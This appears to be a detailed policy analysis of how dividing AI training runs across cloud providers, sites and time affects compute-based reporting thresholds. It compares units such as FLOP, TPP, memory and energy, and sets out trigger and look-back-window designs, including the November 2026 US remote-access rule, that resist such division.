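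Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading developers. At that pace, starting from Covenant-72B, a run over the internet would reach 10^25 FLOP around March 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. Recent growth has been much slower, though. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter project from 2025, used about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the same shortcut, so Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute.

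Training over the internet may be limited more by how many chips volunteer networks can assemble than by the technology. Epoch AI thinks such training is probably feasible in principle at the frontier, but doubts that these networks will gather enough hardware this decade. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is much easier to reach than the frontier, however. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak, and Epoch AI calculates that such a network could train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

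### Later phases that divide more easily

All these runs were pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. Reinforcement learning, which often follows, is easier to spread across sites. The model produces many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The machines generating attempts don't have to exchange gradients. They receive new parameters from time to time and send back text, which is tiny by comparison. They can also use a version of the model that is a few training steps old, so they can keep generating while new parameters are being sent.

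*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained in this way by contributors around the world. Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines and reports that generating attempts took four times as much compute as training. If one provider had hosted the training and others the generation, the training provider would have seen only a fifth of the total compute. Generation also tends to leave chips waiting for memory, so an analyst who assumes 40% utilisation for those chip-hours will probably overestimate the FLOP.

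The advantage is not always worth having. Prime Intellect ran its next and larger project, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

Fine-tuning, in which a model learns from a smaller set of chosen examples, is often too short to be worth splitting across sites. Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned Covenant-72B separately, after the network had finished pretraining it, on 14.8 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the number used in pretraining. If developers do want to split fine-tuning, compression seems to work. Epoch AI cites an experiment, CocktailSGD, that fine-tuned models of up to 20 billion parameters with heavily compressed updates.

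### What a customer would pay

The experiments give speeds and test scores, but not what a commercial customer would pay to split a run across clouds. The table below roughly estimates that cost for the 10^26 FLOP run, whose 70 million chip-hours would cost $350 million at $5 each. The data prices, staff prices and 100,000 steps are assumptions for illustration.

| Cost | Basis | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
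| More compute for the same quality | Eight copies, at the DiLoCo study's 1.5-fold penalty | $175 million |
| The same, on Google's 2026 results | Eight copies, no measurable penalty | Near zero |
| Idle time with mixed chips | Chips working 84% of the time | $67 million |
| Extra engineers | 20 people for a year at $500,000 each | $10 million |
| Lost volume discount | Each percentage point | $3.5 million |
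| Moving updates out of a cloud at every step | 100 billion parameters, 5 cents per gigabyte | $1 million per site |
| Moving updates out every 500 steps | Same | $2,000 per site |

Clouds commonly charge for data that leaves their networks, but these charges are too small for a regulator to count on them to discourage splitting training across sites. Even if the model were ten times as large and the sites shared updates at every step, each site's bill would be about $10 million, or 3% of the cost of the chips. With low-communication training, the bill would hardly be noticeable.

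A customer can also rent a direct link between two clouds, usually paying for both capacity and the data sent. This expense matters mainly for training that shares updates at every step, because low-communication training can use a far slower connection.

Idle time is harder to avoid. If every site must finish before the next exchange, the faster chips have to wait. The Google team mixed two generations of its TPUs, added artificial variation in speed, and found that the chips did useful work only 84% of the time when all eight groups waited for one another. Letting the central program go ahead with whichever group reported first removed the idle time but damaged the model, whose average score on image tests fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. Adding a short grace period for slower groups brought the average back up to 37.0% and kept the chips busy. The test used a small model and chips from one designer,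 so it doesn't show how well a run would combine, say, TPUs with NVIDIA hardware.

Waiting also affects measurement, because the customer pays for chips even while they are idle. If a provider's chips compute only 84% of the time, converting chip-hours to FLOP in the usual way would overstate the FLOP by about 19%, unless the utilisation figure already accounts for the waiting.

Staff costs are uncertain, but the developers' accounts suggest they are substantial. Macrocosmos worked on its system for about a year and ran some 750 experiments before Orion-100B. Cruz argues that the hardware was cheap, because renting the chips for one copy of the model cost about $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a participant in Covenant-72B. But these are hourly prices for joining, and the more expensive chips are several times faster, so the comparison doesn't show that each operation cost less.

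Putting part of a training run at another provider would cost less than the table suggests for developers that already have the software and contracts to use several clouds, such as Anthropic. A small developer with one contract and no such software would have to pay the full cost.

Sequential division avoids most of these drawbacks, because only a checkpoint has to move between providers. For the 100-billion-parameter model, the checkpoint, which holds the parameters and the other numbers the optimiser keeps, might be 1.4 terabytes. Sending it over a 10-gigabit link would take about 19 minutes and cost $70 at the assumed price. Only one copy of the model is ever trained, so no copies can diverge, and the model is as good as if it had stayed at one provider. The main remaining drawbacks are the work of setting up at a new provider and perhaps a lost discount.

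The main constraint on sequential division is cluster size. To finish the example run in 100 days, each provider in turn, and the customer's own cluster, would need all 29,000 or so chips. Sequential division therefore suits a customer who can find one large cluster after another, while anyone who can find only several smaller ones would do better to divide the run in parallel.

### Whether cheaper division defeats compute thresholds

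In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written in autumn 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that people would learn how to avoid a compute-based know-your-customer (KYC) rule from the rule itself. A customer could split a training run into perhaps as few as three or four pieces, each small enough to escape the rule at its facility. Ball was not very worried about OpenAI or other leading companies doing this, but he asked what would happen if another actor did. He expected the methods to improve because large companies, start-ups and universities would all benefit from pooling chips at different sites.

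*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published by March 2025 in the AI policy publication Transformer, took the opposite view without mentioning Ball. In it, the compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only about a dozen companies own enough chips to train a frontier model, even across many locations. Governments could track those companies' purchases, cloud providers know who rents large amounts of compute, and an information-sharing programme among providers could reveal a customer who had split a run. Big fibre projects would also be hard to hide.

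Ball did not know whether a run in his scenario could span data centres with different owners, how far apart they could be, or whether different kinds of hardware would work together. Experiments in 2026 have settled some of this. Covenant-72B used hardware from dozens of independent participants, Orion-100B rented chips from several providers, and Google trained across four regions and mixed two generations of chips. All of these runs used far less than 10^25 FLOP, but different ownership is no longer a technical obstacle in itself.

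Google's training run across four regions needed only 2 to 5 gigabits per second of bandwidth, which Douillard describes as relatively achievable with existing connections between data centres. This weakens Transformer's point about fibre. A larger model would need more bandwidth, but a regulator can't assume that a divided run will involve digging up roads to lay fibre.

Heim and Pilz's argument about ownership is stronger, because low-communication training reduces traffic but not the number of chips needed. But it applies most clearly to frontier models, and legal thresholds are set far below the compute those models use. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in late 2025, so the 10^26 run in the example would use about 0.2% of that stock. Many customers could rent that much from two or three providers without standing out as one of a dozen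 very large customers.

Transformer's article warned that reinforcement learning could make training harder to track. INTELLECT-2's method supports that warning, though at a modest scale.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Ball is right about a trigger that each provider applies only to its own customers, and results since 2024 have strengthened his case. Dividing a training run sequentially among providers would defeat such a trigger even without low-communication training. Heim and Pilz's answer depends on a government arranging for providers to share information. If one did, the invoices would still show the chip-hours, and dividing the run would not lower the total across providers.

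## Which units still add up when work is divided

Adding up several providers' records gives a correct total only if the unit means the same thing at each provider. One chip can do three times as much work in an hour as another, and a dollar buys different amounts of computing at different clouds. Some units also leave out time. A count of chips, for example, shows how fast a customer could compute at one moment, but not how long the customer computed.

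FLOP, chip-hours, energy and spending are volume units, which accumulate over time. Processing speed and memory are capacity units, which measure the hardware available at one moment. In the table, performance-weighted chip-hours are chip-hours multiplied by each chip's speed relative to a reference chip, such as the H100. Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export-control measure of chip speed, and accelerator memory is the memory attached to AI chips.

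| Unit | Can it be summed across providers? | Effect of division | Effect of older chips | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Yes | Lowers each provider's figure; total stays the same or rises | None at equal utilisation | Provider, by conversion; customer, directly |
| Raw chip-hours | Only for the same chip model | As for FLOP | Raise it | Provider, from invoices |
| Performance-weighted chip-hours | Yes | As for FLOP | None, if the weights suit the number format | Provider, from invoices and data sheets |
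| Energy | Yes, if all the meters cover the same equipment | As for FLOP, plus waste while chips wait | Raise it | Data-centre operator, electricity supplier |
| Spending | Only roughly | Lowers each provider's figure; total usually rises | Depends on price | Customer, provider |
| Installed TPP | Yes, for chips in use at the same time | Parallel division lowers each site's figure; sequential division need not | None, unless a rule leaves out slower chips | Exporter, provider, owner |
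| Accelerator memory | Yes, for chips in use at the same time | As for TPP | Usually raise it | Exporter, provider, owner |
| Link speed | No | Low-communication training reduces the speed needed | Little | Network operator, provider |

Division does not reduce the total FLOP needed for a model of a given quality, and parallel division can raise it. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute simulates large divided runs and separates the operations that the chips perform from the single-site training they are worth:

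single-site equivalent = operations performed × efficiency

Drift between copies of the model causes the largest efficiency loss in most of the simulated runs, and by itself reduces efficiency to between 0.15 and 0.90. At an efficiency of 0.5, a divided run would need 2 × 10^26 FLOP to match a single-site run of 10^26 FLOP. Legal thresholds are based on the operations performed, so a customer who divides a run inefficiently gets a weaker model for the same number of operations.

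### How TPP handles number formats

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,824. At 8 bits, its speed roughly doubles but the bit length halves, so its TPP is nearly the same. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts. NVIDIA's previous generation, the A100, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has a TPP of 4,992.

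Limits stated in operations per second are ambiguous unless they specify a number format. The 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, but did not specify a format. A cluster of 60,000 H100s would be below that level at 16 bits and above it at 8 bits. Its TPP is about 950 million at either precision.

Another US definition already accounted for bit length. The accounting firm KPMG quotes the 2022 export-control definition of a supercomputer as a system with 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. Multiplying trillions of operations per second by bit length gives 6.4 million for both thresholds.

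Such measures can go out of date. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the US gave up an older measure, composite theoretical performance, because it had not kept up with computer design. The old measure rated systems built from cheap, widely available processors as equal to specialised machines that mattered more for national security. Its replacement counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, so it would be useless for measuring AI training in 16 or 8 bits. TPP could also become misleading, because a chip with exceptionally fast 4-bit arithmetic would have a high TPP even if it trained models in 16 bits no faster than its rivals.

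To get from TPP to FLOP, an analyst has to put back the number format, the time and the utilisation:

FLOP = total TPP × 10^12 ÷ bit length × seconds in use × utilisation

The same TPP therefore yields twice as many FLOP at 8 bits as at 16. The rest of the example run uses 16-bit numbers.

Regulators can easily obtain TPP figures. Exporters must state the total TPP of each item when they apply for a licence to export controlled AI chips, according to an August 2026 copy of the US regulations on the website CustomsMobile. These figures show how much capacity an exporter asked to ship, but not how much work the chips later did.

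### A limit at each site and a total across all of them

Capacity units suit export controls because an exporter can't measure how much computing a buyer does with the hardware after the sale. Egan and Heim point out that nobody can take chips back or control their use once they have left the country, whereas a cloud provider can still see how much each customer uses and can cut off access.

In November 2026, the United States nevertheless applied a capacity unit to cloud access. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that for years US export controls had not treated renting out computing power as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute"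 to companies headquartered in China and certain other places.

The threshold is a capacity, despite the word "volumes". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives it as 12 million aggregate TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. A customer who uses that capacity for a year can perform 365 times as many operations as one who uses it for a day, but the TPP figure is the same for both.

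A capacity limit restricts a run's total FLOP only if something also limits how long the run lasts. Competition does this to some extent. If chips, software and budgets are all improving, a developer who starts later can overtake a very long run. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth attempting:

longest run in years = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

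Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so recent multiples of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 give a longest run of about four and a half months. In that time, hardware rated at 12 million TPP and running at 40% utilisation would perform about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Rahman also considers a world in which an international agreement has sharply slowed AI progress and the longest run is 740 days. Over that period, the same hardware would perform 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the EU threshold. A capacity limit that is tight enough today could therefore become too loose if regulation slowed the field.

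Splitting work among sites weakens a capacity limit more directly. Suppose a rule applies to any cluster above a certain capacity, and ten sites each have 90% of that capacity. The rule covers none of them, although together they have nine times the limit. No single site's capacity figure would reveal this, however accurate it was.

In the running example, a capacity figure shows different things depending on how the work is divided. The table assumes the whole run lasts 100 days on H100s, with the four sites working either all at once or one after another.

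| Where the work runs | FLOP in either case | TPP if all run at once | TPP if they run in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | 3 × 10^25 | 139 million | 463 million |
| Cloud B | 2.5 × 10^25 | 116 million | 463 million |
| Cloud C | 2 × 10^25 | 93 million | 463 million |
| Owned cluster | 2.5 × 10^25 | 116 million | 463 million |
| Sum | 10^26 | 463 million | 1,852 million |

If the sites take turns, each of them has enough hardware for the whole run. Cloud C records only a fifth of the FLOP, but its TPP is as high as if it had done all the work. For this reason, Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate both the total operations and the rate. A customer whose rate is high enough for a reportable run may deserve a closer look even if its total falls below the reporting threshold.

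Adding the four figures in the last column overstates capacity. They total 1,852 million TPP, but the customer never used more than 463 million at a time. Before adding TPP across providers, an analyst therefore needs to know when each block of chips was available. FLOP from different months can be added without those dates.

### Where one cluster ends and the next begins

Any limit on capacity needs a definition of the cluster it applies to. The 2022 supercomputer definition was based on physical space, while the 2023 executive order used link speed. According to Heim and colleagues, the order made a cluster reportable if it combined 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second.

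Link speeds can't be added across sites, because two 100-gigabit connections in different cities don't make a 200-gigabit one. Link speed can help show whether machines could have trained a model together, but low-communication training has made it a poor guide to that. Google's four-region run used links far slower than the order's cut-off. In Rahman's simulation, connections of 0.1 gigabits per second roughly triple the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run but don't prevent it, and the delay before each message arrives makes no significant difference.

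The November 2026 rule defines the boundary by what the sites do. According to Morrison Foerster, the 12 million TPP can be at one data centre or across "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This definition suits divided training better because a slow link can still count. It is less clear whether the definition covers two competing clouds connected only by a customer sending updates between them every few hours. The firm calls the aggregation method a key issue for industry to raise, and the government is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

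### Moving a quarter of the run to older chips

So far, every site in the example has used H100s. Suppose the customer fills its own cluster with A100s instead and does the same quarter of the run there, still in 100 days and at 40% utilisation.

| Measure of the owned quarter | On H100s | On A100s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | None |
| Raw chip-hours | 17.5 million | 56 million | 3.2 times |
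| H100-equivalent chip-hours | 17.5 million | 17.5 million | None |
| Chip energy | 12 GWh | 22 GWh | 1.8 times |
| Installed TPP | 116 million | 116 million | None |
| Accelerator memory, at 80 GB per chip | 585 terabytes | 1,850 terabytes | 3.2 times |

Raw chip-hours are now misleading for the whole run. The total rises from 70 million to about 108 million, and the owned cluster seems to have done more than half the work, although it did only a quarter. An analyst who treated every hour as an H100 hour would calculate 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^26.

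Weighting solves this. An A100 is 0.315 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, so 56 million A100 hours count as about 17.5 million H100 hours:

weighted chip-hours = chip-hours × chip's peak speed ÷ reference chip's peak speed

The weight given to an A100 hour depends on the number format. The H100 has hardware for 8-bit floating-point numbers and the A100 doesn't, so if the cloud H100s trained in 8 bits and the owned A100s trained in 16, an A100 hour would be worth about 0.16 of an H100 hour. Weighting also assumes that both chips reach the same share of their peak speed. Old machines with slower memory or networks might reach a smaller share, which would make the A100 total too high.

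Counting only listed new chips causes a different error. If the list included the H100 but not the A100, the regulated total would omit the entire quarter run on the owned cluster, just as if that cluster had filed no report. Weighting the hours couldn't restore it, because the rule doesn't count hours on unlisted chips.

US export controls would cover this particular share. They classify chips mainly by performance, under categories that were simplified in 2023. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023) describes that simplification. The main cut-off set that year was a TPP of 4,800. The A100 is just above it, but its predecessor, the V100 of 2017, is below it, with a TPP of about 2,000. A limit on aggregate TPP that counts only chips above a cut-off therefore leaves out older chips such as the V100, even though TPP itself treats old and new chips alike.

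The gap gets less useful to a customer as the chips get older. On V100s, the same quarter of the run would take about 139 million chip-hours, eight times as many as on H100s, and more than three times the energy. But the gap doesn't disappear quickly. Rahman notes that proposed tracking features for new chips, such as location checks, mostly can't be added to chips already in use, and that training methods which mix hardware let a developer supplement tracked chips with older, unregistered ones. For measurement, recording every chip model and giving slow chips a low weight is safer than leaving them out.

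### Energy and spending as rough checks

Unlike units taken from an invoice, energy can be metered whether the customer rents the chips or owns them. The 12 and 22 GWh in the table are calculated from the chips' rated maximum power, which is 700 watts for the H100 and 400 watts for the A100. A meter for the whole building would show more because it would include cooling, processors and network equipment.

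Converting energy back into FLOP is less reliable. Chips use electricity to move data as well as to calculate, and Heim and colleagues note that calibrating power readings for a particular device may improve the estimate. The estimate depends just as much on the chip model. If an analyst attributed the owned cluster's 22 GWh to H100s, the result would be 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the true figure. When no other data is available, an analyst can still get a rough upper limit by assuming the most efficient chip and a high utilisation.

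Dividing the work can also raise energy use without adding any training. Chips still draw power while they wait for updates from other sites, though less than when they are busy.

Spending is the least consistent of the volume units. If the price of a chip-hour fell from $5 to $2.50, the example run's $350 million would buy enough chip-hours for 2 × 10^26 FLOP. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rental price of one of NVIDIA's newer chips fell in November 2026, as new US chip rules took effect. A dollar threshold would need regular revision to keep representing the same amount of compute.

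Owned hardware distorts spending figures even more. Rahman assumes a price of $25,000 per H100, which rises to about $50,000 with the allowance for servers and networking. At that rate, the 7,300 H100s in the owned cluster would cost about $370 million to buy, whereas renting them for the run would cost $88 million. The purchased hardware can also be used for years after the run. Adding its full price to the cloud bills would therefore greatly overstate the owned cluster's share, while counting only the cloud bills would leave the cluster out.

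Spending records are more useful for identifying suppliers than for measuring how much compute they provided. A large payment to an unfamiliar data-centre company is a reason to ask how many chip-hours it supplied.

### What a memory limit adds

Rahman's simulation suggests that a well-funded developer could exceed existing legal thresholds using sites that are each too small to fall under any current or proposed reporting rule. Rahman's main proposal for changing the unit is to limit accelerator memory as well as speed.

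DiLoCo and similar methods need a full copy of the model at every site, so a site with fast chips but little memory can't train a large model this way, however long it runs.

A limit on speed alone therefore favours older chips. In the example, the A100 cluster has the same TPP as the H100 cluster but more than three times the memory. Rahman notes that every cluster-reporting threshold enacted or proposed so far defines size by computing speed, which leaves out this difference. The proposed change would cover a cluster that exceeds a reference group of H100s in either speed or memory.

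In the simulation, this cuts the largest model that an unregistered site could hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The developer can respond by training a smaller model on much more data, but beyond a certain point this is inefficient, because a model that is small for its compute budget improves less with each additional operation than a larger one would. The developer can also spread one copy of the model over several sites, as the Pluralis-8B project did, and compress the intermediate results that pass between them.

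Rahman estimates that the memory limit would force the developer to use about five times as many sites for a model of equal quality, and would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by roughly half. The extra sites are probably the stronger deterrent. A developer who badly wants a model might pay 50% more, but the extra sites would require many more leases, deliveries and employees, any of which could bring the project to a regulator's attention.

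These estimates come from a simulation that Rahman extrapolated far beyond the experiments behind its main efficiency factors. Those experiments used models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies, while the conclusions cover models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, the largest real run of this kind that Rahman cites, used about a twentieth of 10^25 FLOP.

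Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact values uncertain, especially above 10^26 FLOP. Under pessimistic assumptions about compressing intermediate results, the useful compute at 2,000 sites falls by 49%. Spreading a model over several sites depends on that compression, so if the pessimistic assumptions are right, a memory limit would hurt the developer more than the central estimate implies. With better compression, it would hurt the developer less.

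The proposal counts only high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in data-centre AI chips. Rahman expects this to exempt research workstations, single servers and graphics-rendering farms. It would also leave out most of the consumer machines that trained Pluralis-8B, though that run was tiny.

### Which units to use together

FLOP and installed TPP are the best pair of measures for rented hardware. FLOP add up across providers and over time, so once someone combines the records, the total stays accurate whether the work is divided sequentially, divided in parallel, or run for a long time on a small cluster. Installed TPP gives a single provider an early sign of sequential division, because every stage needs a large cluster. Parallel division lowers both figures at each provider, so measuring the whole run requires the combined FLOP total.

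For hardware without usage records, TPP is more useful when combined with accelerator memory. A regulator can work out both from a list of chips, without knowing what the owner ran on them. TPP gives an upper bound on how fast a site can train, and memory gives one on how large a model it can hold, but neither shows how much training took place.

Weighted chip-hours and energy can be checked against each other because they come from different instruments. If the owner of the cluster in the example reported 17.5 million H100 hours but its chips had used 22 GWh, the metered energy would be nearly twice what H100s could use in that time. The owner might have older chips or have left out some hours, and a list of chip models would help show which. Chip-hours and spending are less useful for checking each other because both usually come from the same invoice and will be missing together.

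A rule's coverage depends as much on how it combines units as on which units it uses. The 2023 executive order required reporting only for clusters with both high computing speed and fast links, so a cluster without fast links didn't have to be reported however much hardware it had. Rahman's proposal would cover a cluster with either high computing speed or large memory, so falling short on one measure would not exempt a cluster that met the other.

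A 2026 export rule for individual chips works similarly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of some chip exports to China and Macau. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a chip qualifies only if it has both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can read and write its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

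Link speed can't be used as a condition for counting sites, because many ordinary data centres have fast networks and a rule that covered all of them would be unworkable. It is more useful as evidence that particular sites worked together.

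## Setting triggers and time windows that division does not defeat

A provider has to report a customer only when the customer's total reaches the reporting trigger. If N providers each record a total just below a trigger of T, nobody reports anything, and the customer's unreported total can approach:

largest unreported total = N × T

To guarantee at least one report on any run that reaches the legal threshold, a regulator has to set the trigger no higher than that threshold divided by the number of sites, N. In the running example, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and four sites, the highest such trigger is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Cloud A would then report its 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and Cloud B would only just reach the trigger. Cloud C, with 2 × 10^25, would not have to report. The regulator would know about the customer but would have records for just over half of the run.

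A margin improves this:

trigger = legal threshold ÷ (N × margin)

A margin of 2.5 gives a trigger of 10^25 FLOP, which all three clouds exceed. However a 10^26 FLOP run is split among four sites, at most three can fall below this trigger, so if all four must report, less than 30% of the run can be missing from the reports. The customer's own cluster did 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the trigger, but would still be missing unless the rule required its owner to report as a cloud provider does.

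The margin also has to absorb measurement errors. If a provider assumes 40% utilisation and the chips really achieve 60%, it will record 10^25 FLOP when the customer has used 1.5 × 10^25. With that error at four sites, up to 6 × 10^25 FLOP could be missed, which is still below the threshold. Mistaking 8-bit training for 16-bit as well would double that maximum to 1.2 × 10^26, and the guarantee would fail. A margin of 3, which puts the trigger at about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, would just cover both errors.

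Choosing N, the number of places that a rule counts separately, takes more judgement because it depends on the rule as well as on the customer. If the rule counts each account separately, N has no practical limit and no useful trigger is low enough. If it counts each data centre separately, N could be in the hundreds. If it adds up accounts and data centres within each company, N falls to the number of companies that can supply a meaningful share of the run. Heim and colleagues thought that splitting a next-generation run among more than ten providers would be impractical. If a run at a 10^26 threshold is split evenly among exactly ten, each share only just reaches a 10^25 trigger, which leaves no margin.

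### What a low trigger costs

The EU's legal threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Dividing it by four sites and by the same margin of 2.5 gives a trigger of 10^24 FLOP. The table converts these amounts into H100 use at 40% utilisation.

| Customer's total | Chip-hours | Cost at $5 per hour | Cost at $2.50 per hour | H100s in use all year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.7 million | $3.5 million | $1.8 million | 80 |
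| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | $35 million | $18 million | 800 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | $350 million | $175 million | 8,000 |

A customer who spends $35 million a year on AI chips is probably a large company with its own account manager at the provider. One who spends $3.5 million could be a university, a hospital group or a start-up that has never trained a large model. Eighty H100s fill only ten eight-chip servers. Because a provider can't tell training from other work, a company that only runs finished models for its users would count too.

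How many more customers the lower trigger would cover depends on how usage varies among them. Company sizes often follow a pattern in which a cut-off ten times lower takes in about ten times as many companies. If AI usage follows the same pattern, lowering the trigger from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would produce about ten times as many reports. Epoch AI estimates that the world's chips were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s in late 2025. Shared evenly, they could bring at most about 20,000 customers to 10^25 FLOP in a year, or 200,000 to 10^24. The real numbers would be much smaller because a few developers use a large share of the chips.

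Much of the burden comes from what a provider must do once a customer reaches the trigger. Checking who owns a company takes staff time. Reporting a customer's name and chip-hours takes very little, because the provider already has both on an invoice. A regulator could require only that report at 10^24 FLOP and reserve full KYC checks for customers who reach a higher level, either at one provider or in total. The low trigger would still supply the figures needed to find a divided run. It would also give the regulator commercial information about many ordinary customers, which is a drawback even if the paperwork is light.

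### Totals that reset

A trigger also needs a look-back window, the period over which the provider sums a customer's usage. Providers bill by the month, so a monthly total is the obvious choice, but a total that returns to zero at the end of each month divides a run by date just as separate providers divide it by place. If a run touches K periods, the largest unreported total becomes:

N × K × T

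A 100-day run touches at least four calendar months. With four sites and a monthly trigger of 10^25 FLOP, up to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP could go unreported, more than the whole example run uses.

The next table assumes that the three clouds work at a steady rate for the same 100 days. The quarterly column also assumes that the quarter ends halfway through the run.

| Provider | Whole run | Largest 30-day total | Largest quarterly total | Largest rolling 12-month total |
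|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | 3 × 10^25 | 0.9 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Cloud B | 2.5 × 10^25 | 0.75 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Cloud C | 2 × 10^25 | 0.6 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |

With monthly totals, no cloud reaches 10^25, although each supplies at least twice that amount overall. With quarterly totals, all three reach it, though Cloud C barely does.

In a rolling window, the provider adds each new day's usage to the total and drops the oldest day's. The total never resets on a fixed date, so a run's start date makes no difference. With a rolling 12-month window, Cloud A would reach the trigger on the 34th day of the run, Cloud B on the 40th and Cloud C on the 50th. The regulator would have all three reports by halfway through the run.

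A rolling window does not help if it is too short. A rolling 30-day total for Cloud A would never exceed 0.9 × 10^25 either. A regulator who wants monthly figures can lower the trigger in proportion, but the trigger then becomes a limit on the rate of computing. It catches brief bursts by customers whose yearly use is small and misses slow runs on modest hardware.

At the other extreme, a provider could keep a lifetime total of each customer's compute. No run could then outlast the window, but a customer who used 80 H100s continuously would reach 10^25 FLOP after ten years without ever running a large job. The window should be longer than any plausible training run, but not much longer.

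### How long a training run can last

Epoch AI's formula for the longest run worth attempting, which divides 1 by the combined growth rate of hardware, software and spending, gives a starting point. The reasoning behind it begins with a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier allows more days of training. Starting later allows better chips, better methods and a larger budget, all of which make each day of training worth more. If the combined growth rate is g, a run that starts at time s and ends at time D is worth:

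effective compute = (D − s) × e^(g × s)

This is greatest when the length of the run, D − s, equals 1 ÷ g. A developer who planned a longer run would get a better model by starting later.

At recent growth rates, a day of training becomes about 25% more valuable for each month the developer waits to start. A developer with five and a half months left who waited a month would lose 18% of the training time but still come out about 2% ahead. With four and a half months left, the same delay would use up 22% of the time and leave the developer about 3% behind. The best run length is about four and a half months. Actual runs can be much shorter. At 40% utilisation, Meta's 16,384 H100s would have needed about 68 days to train Llama 3.1 405B.

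The formula assumes that growth is steady and predictable, that the developer fixes the chips, software and budget on the first day, and that the developer wants the best model by a certain date. A developer who cared more about staying unnoticed might accept a slower and less efficient run.

The spending term suits a leading company better than it suits a smaller developer with a fixed grant, or one who already owns the chips. Removing terms from the formula gives longer runs:

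| What improves while the developer waits | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Hardware, software and budget | 4.5 months |
| Hardware and software, with a fixed budget | 8.5 months |
| Software only, on chips the developer already owns | 11 months |
| Hardware only | 38 months |

A rolling 12-month window covers the first three cases. The fourth would require software progress to stop, which seems unlikely given recent experience, though Rahman's scenario of an international slowdown comes closer to this. The longest run in that scenario is 740 days, so a regulator would need a window of more than two years. It would be sensible to set the window's length in guidance that officials can revise, and to review it when the growth rates change.

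Sequential division weakens the assumption that a run's chips stay fixed. A customer who moves a run to another provider halfway through can switch to newer hardware, so the run can reasonably last longer than the formula suggests. The 12-month window is enough for each provider, which hosts only one stage, but whoever adds up the providers' records may need a longer one.

### The US remote-access rule of November 2026

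The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 has no look-back window, because its threshold is a capacity. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant compute to a covered customer. A covered customer is a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by not asking who the data centre's customers will be.

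If a data centre starts serving covered customers above the threshold after delivery, the Bureau of Industry and Security still requires its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer to get a licence. Data centres that served such customers before the rule have 90 days to get one, until 17 February 2027 according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter.

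Under the export regulations, as copied by CustomsMobile, licence applicants calculate an aggregate by adding up the TPP of every chip. The rule's threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform:

758 chips × 2,160 hours × 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per hour ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a sixteenth of the compute behind Llama 3.1 405B, so the threshold is low enough to catch a large run even after it has been divided considerably. The example run uses 463 million TPP when all its sites work at once, which is 39 times the threshold. Cloud C alone supplies 93 million. If the customer were Chinese, each of the three clouds would be well over the threshold by itself.

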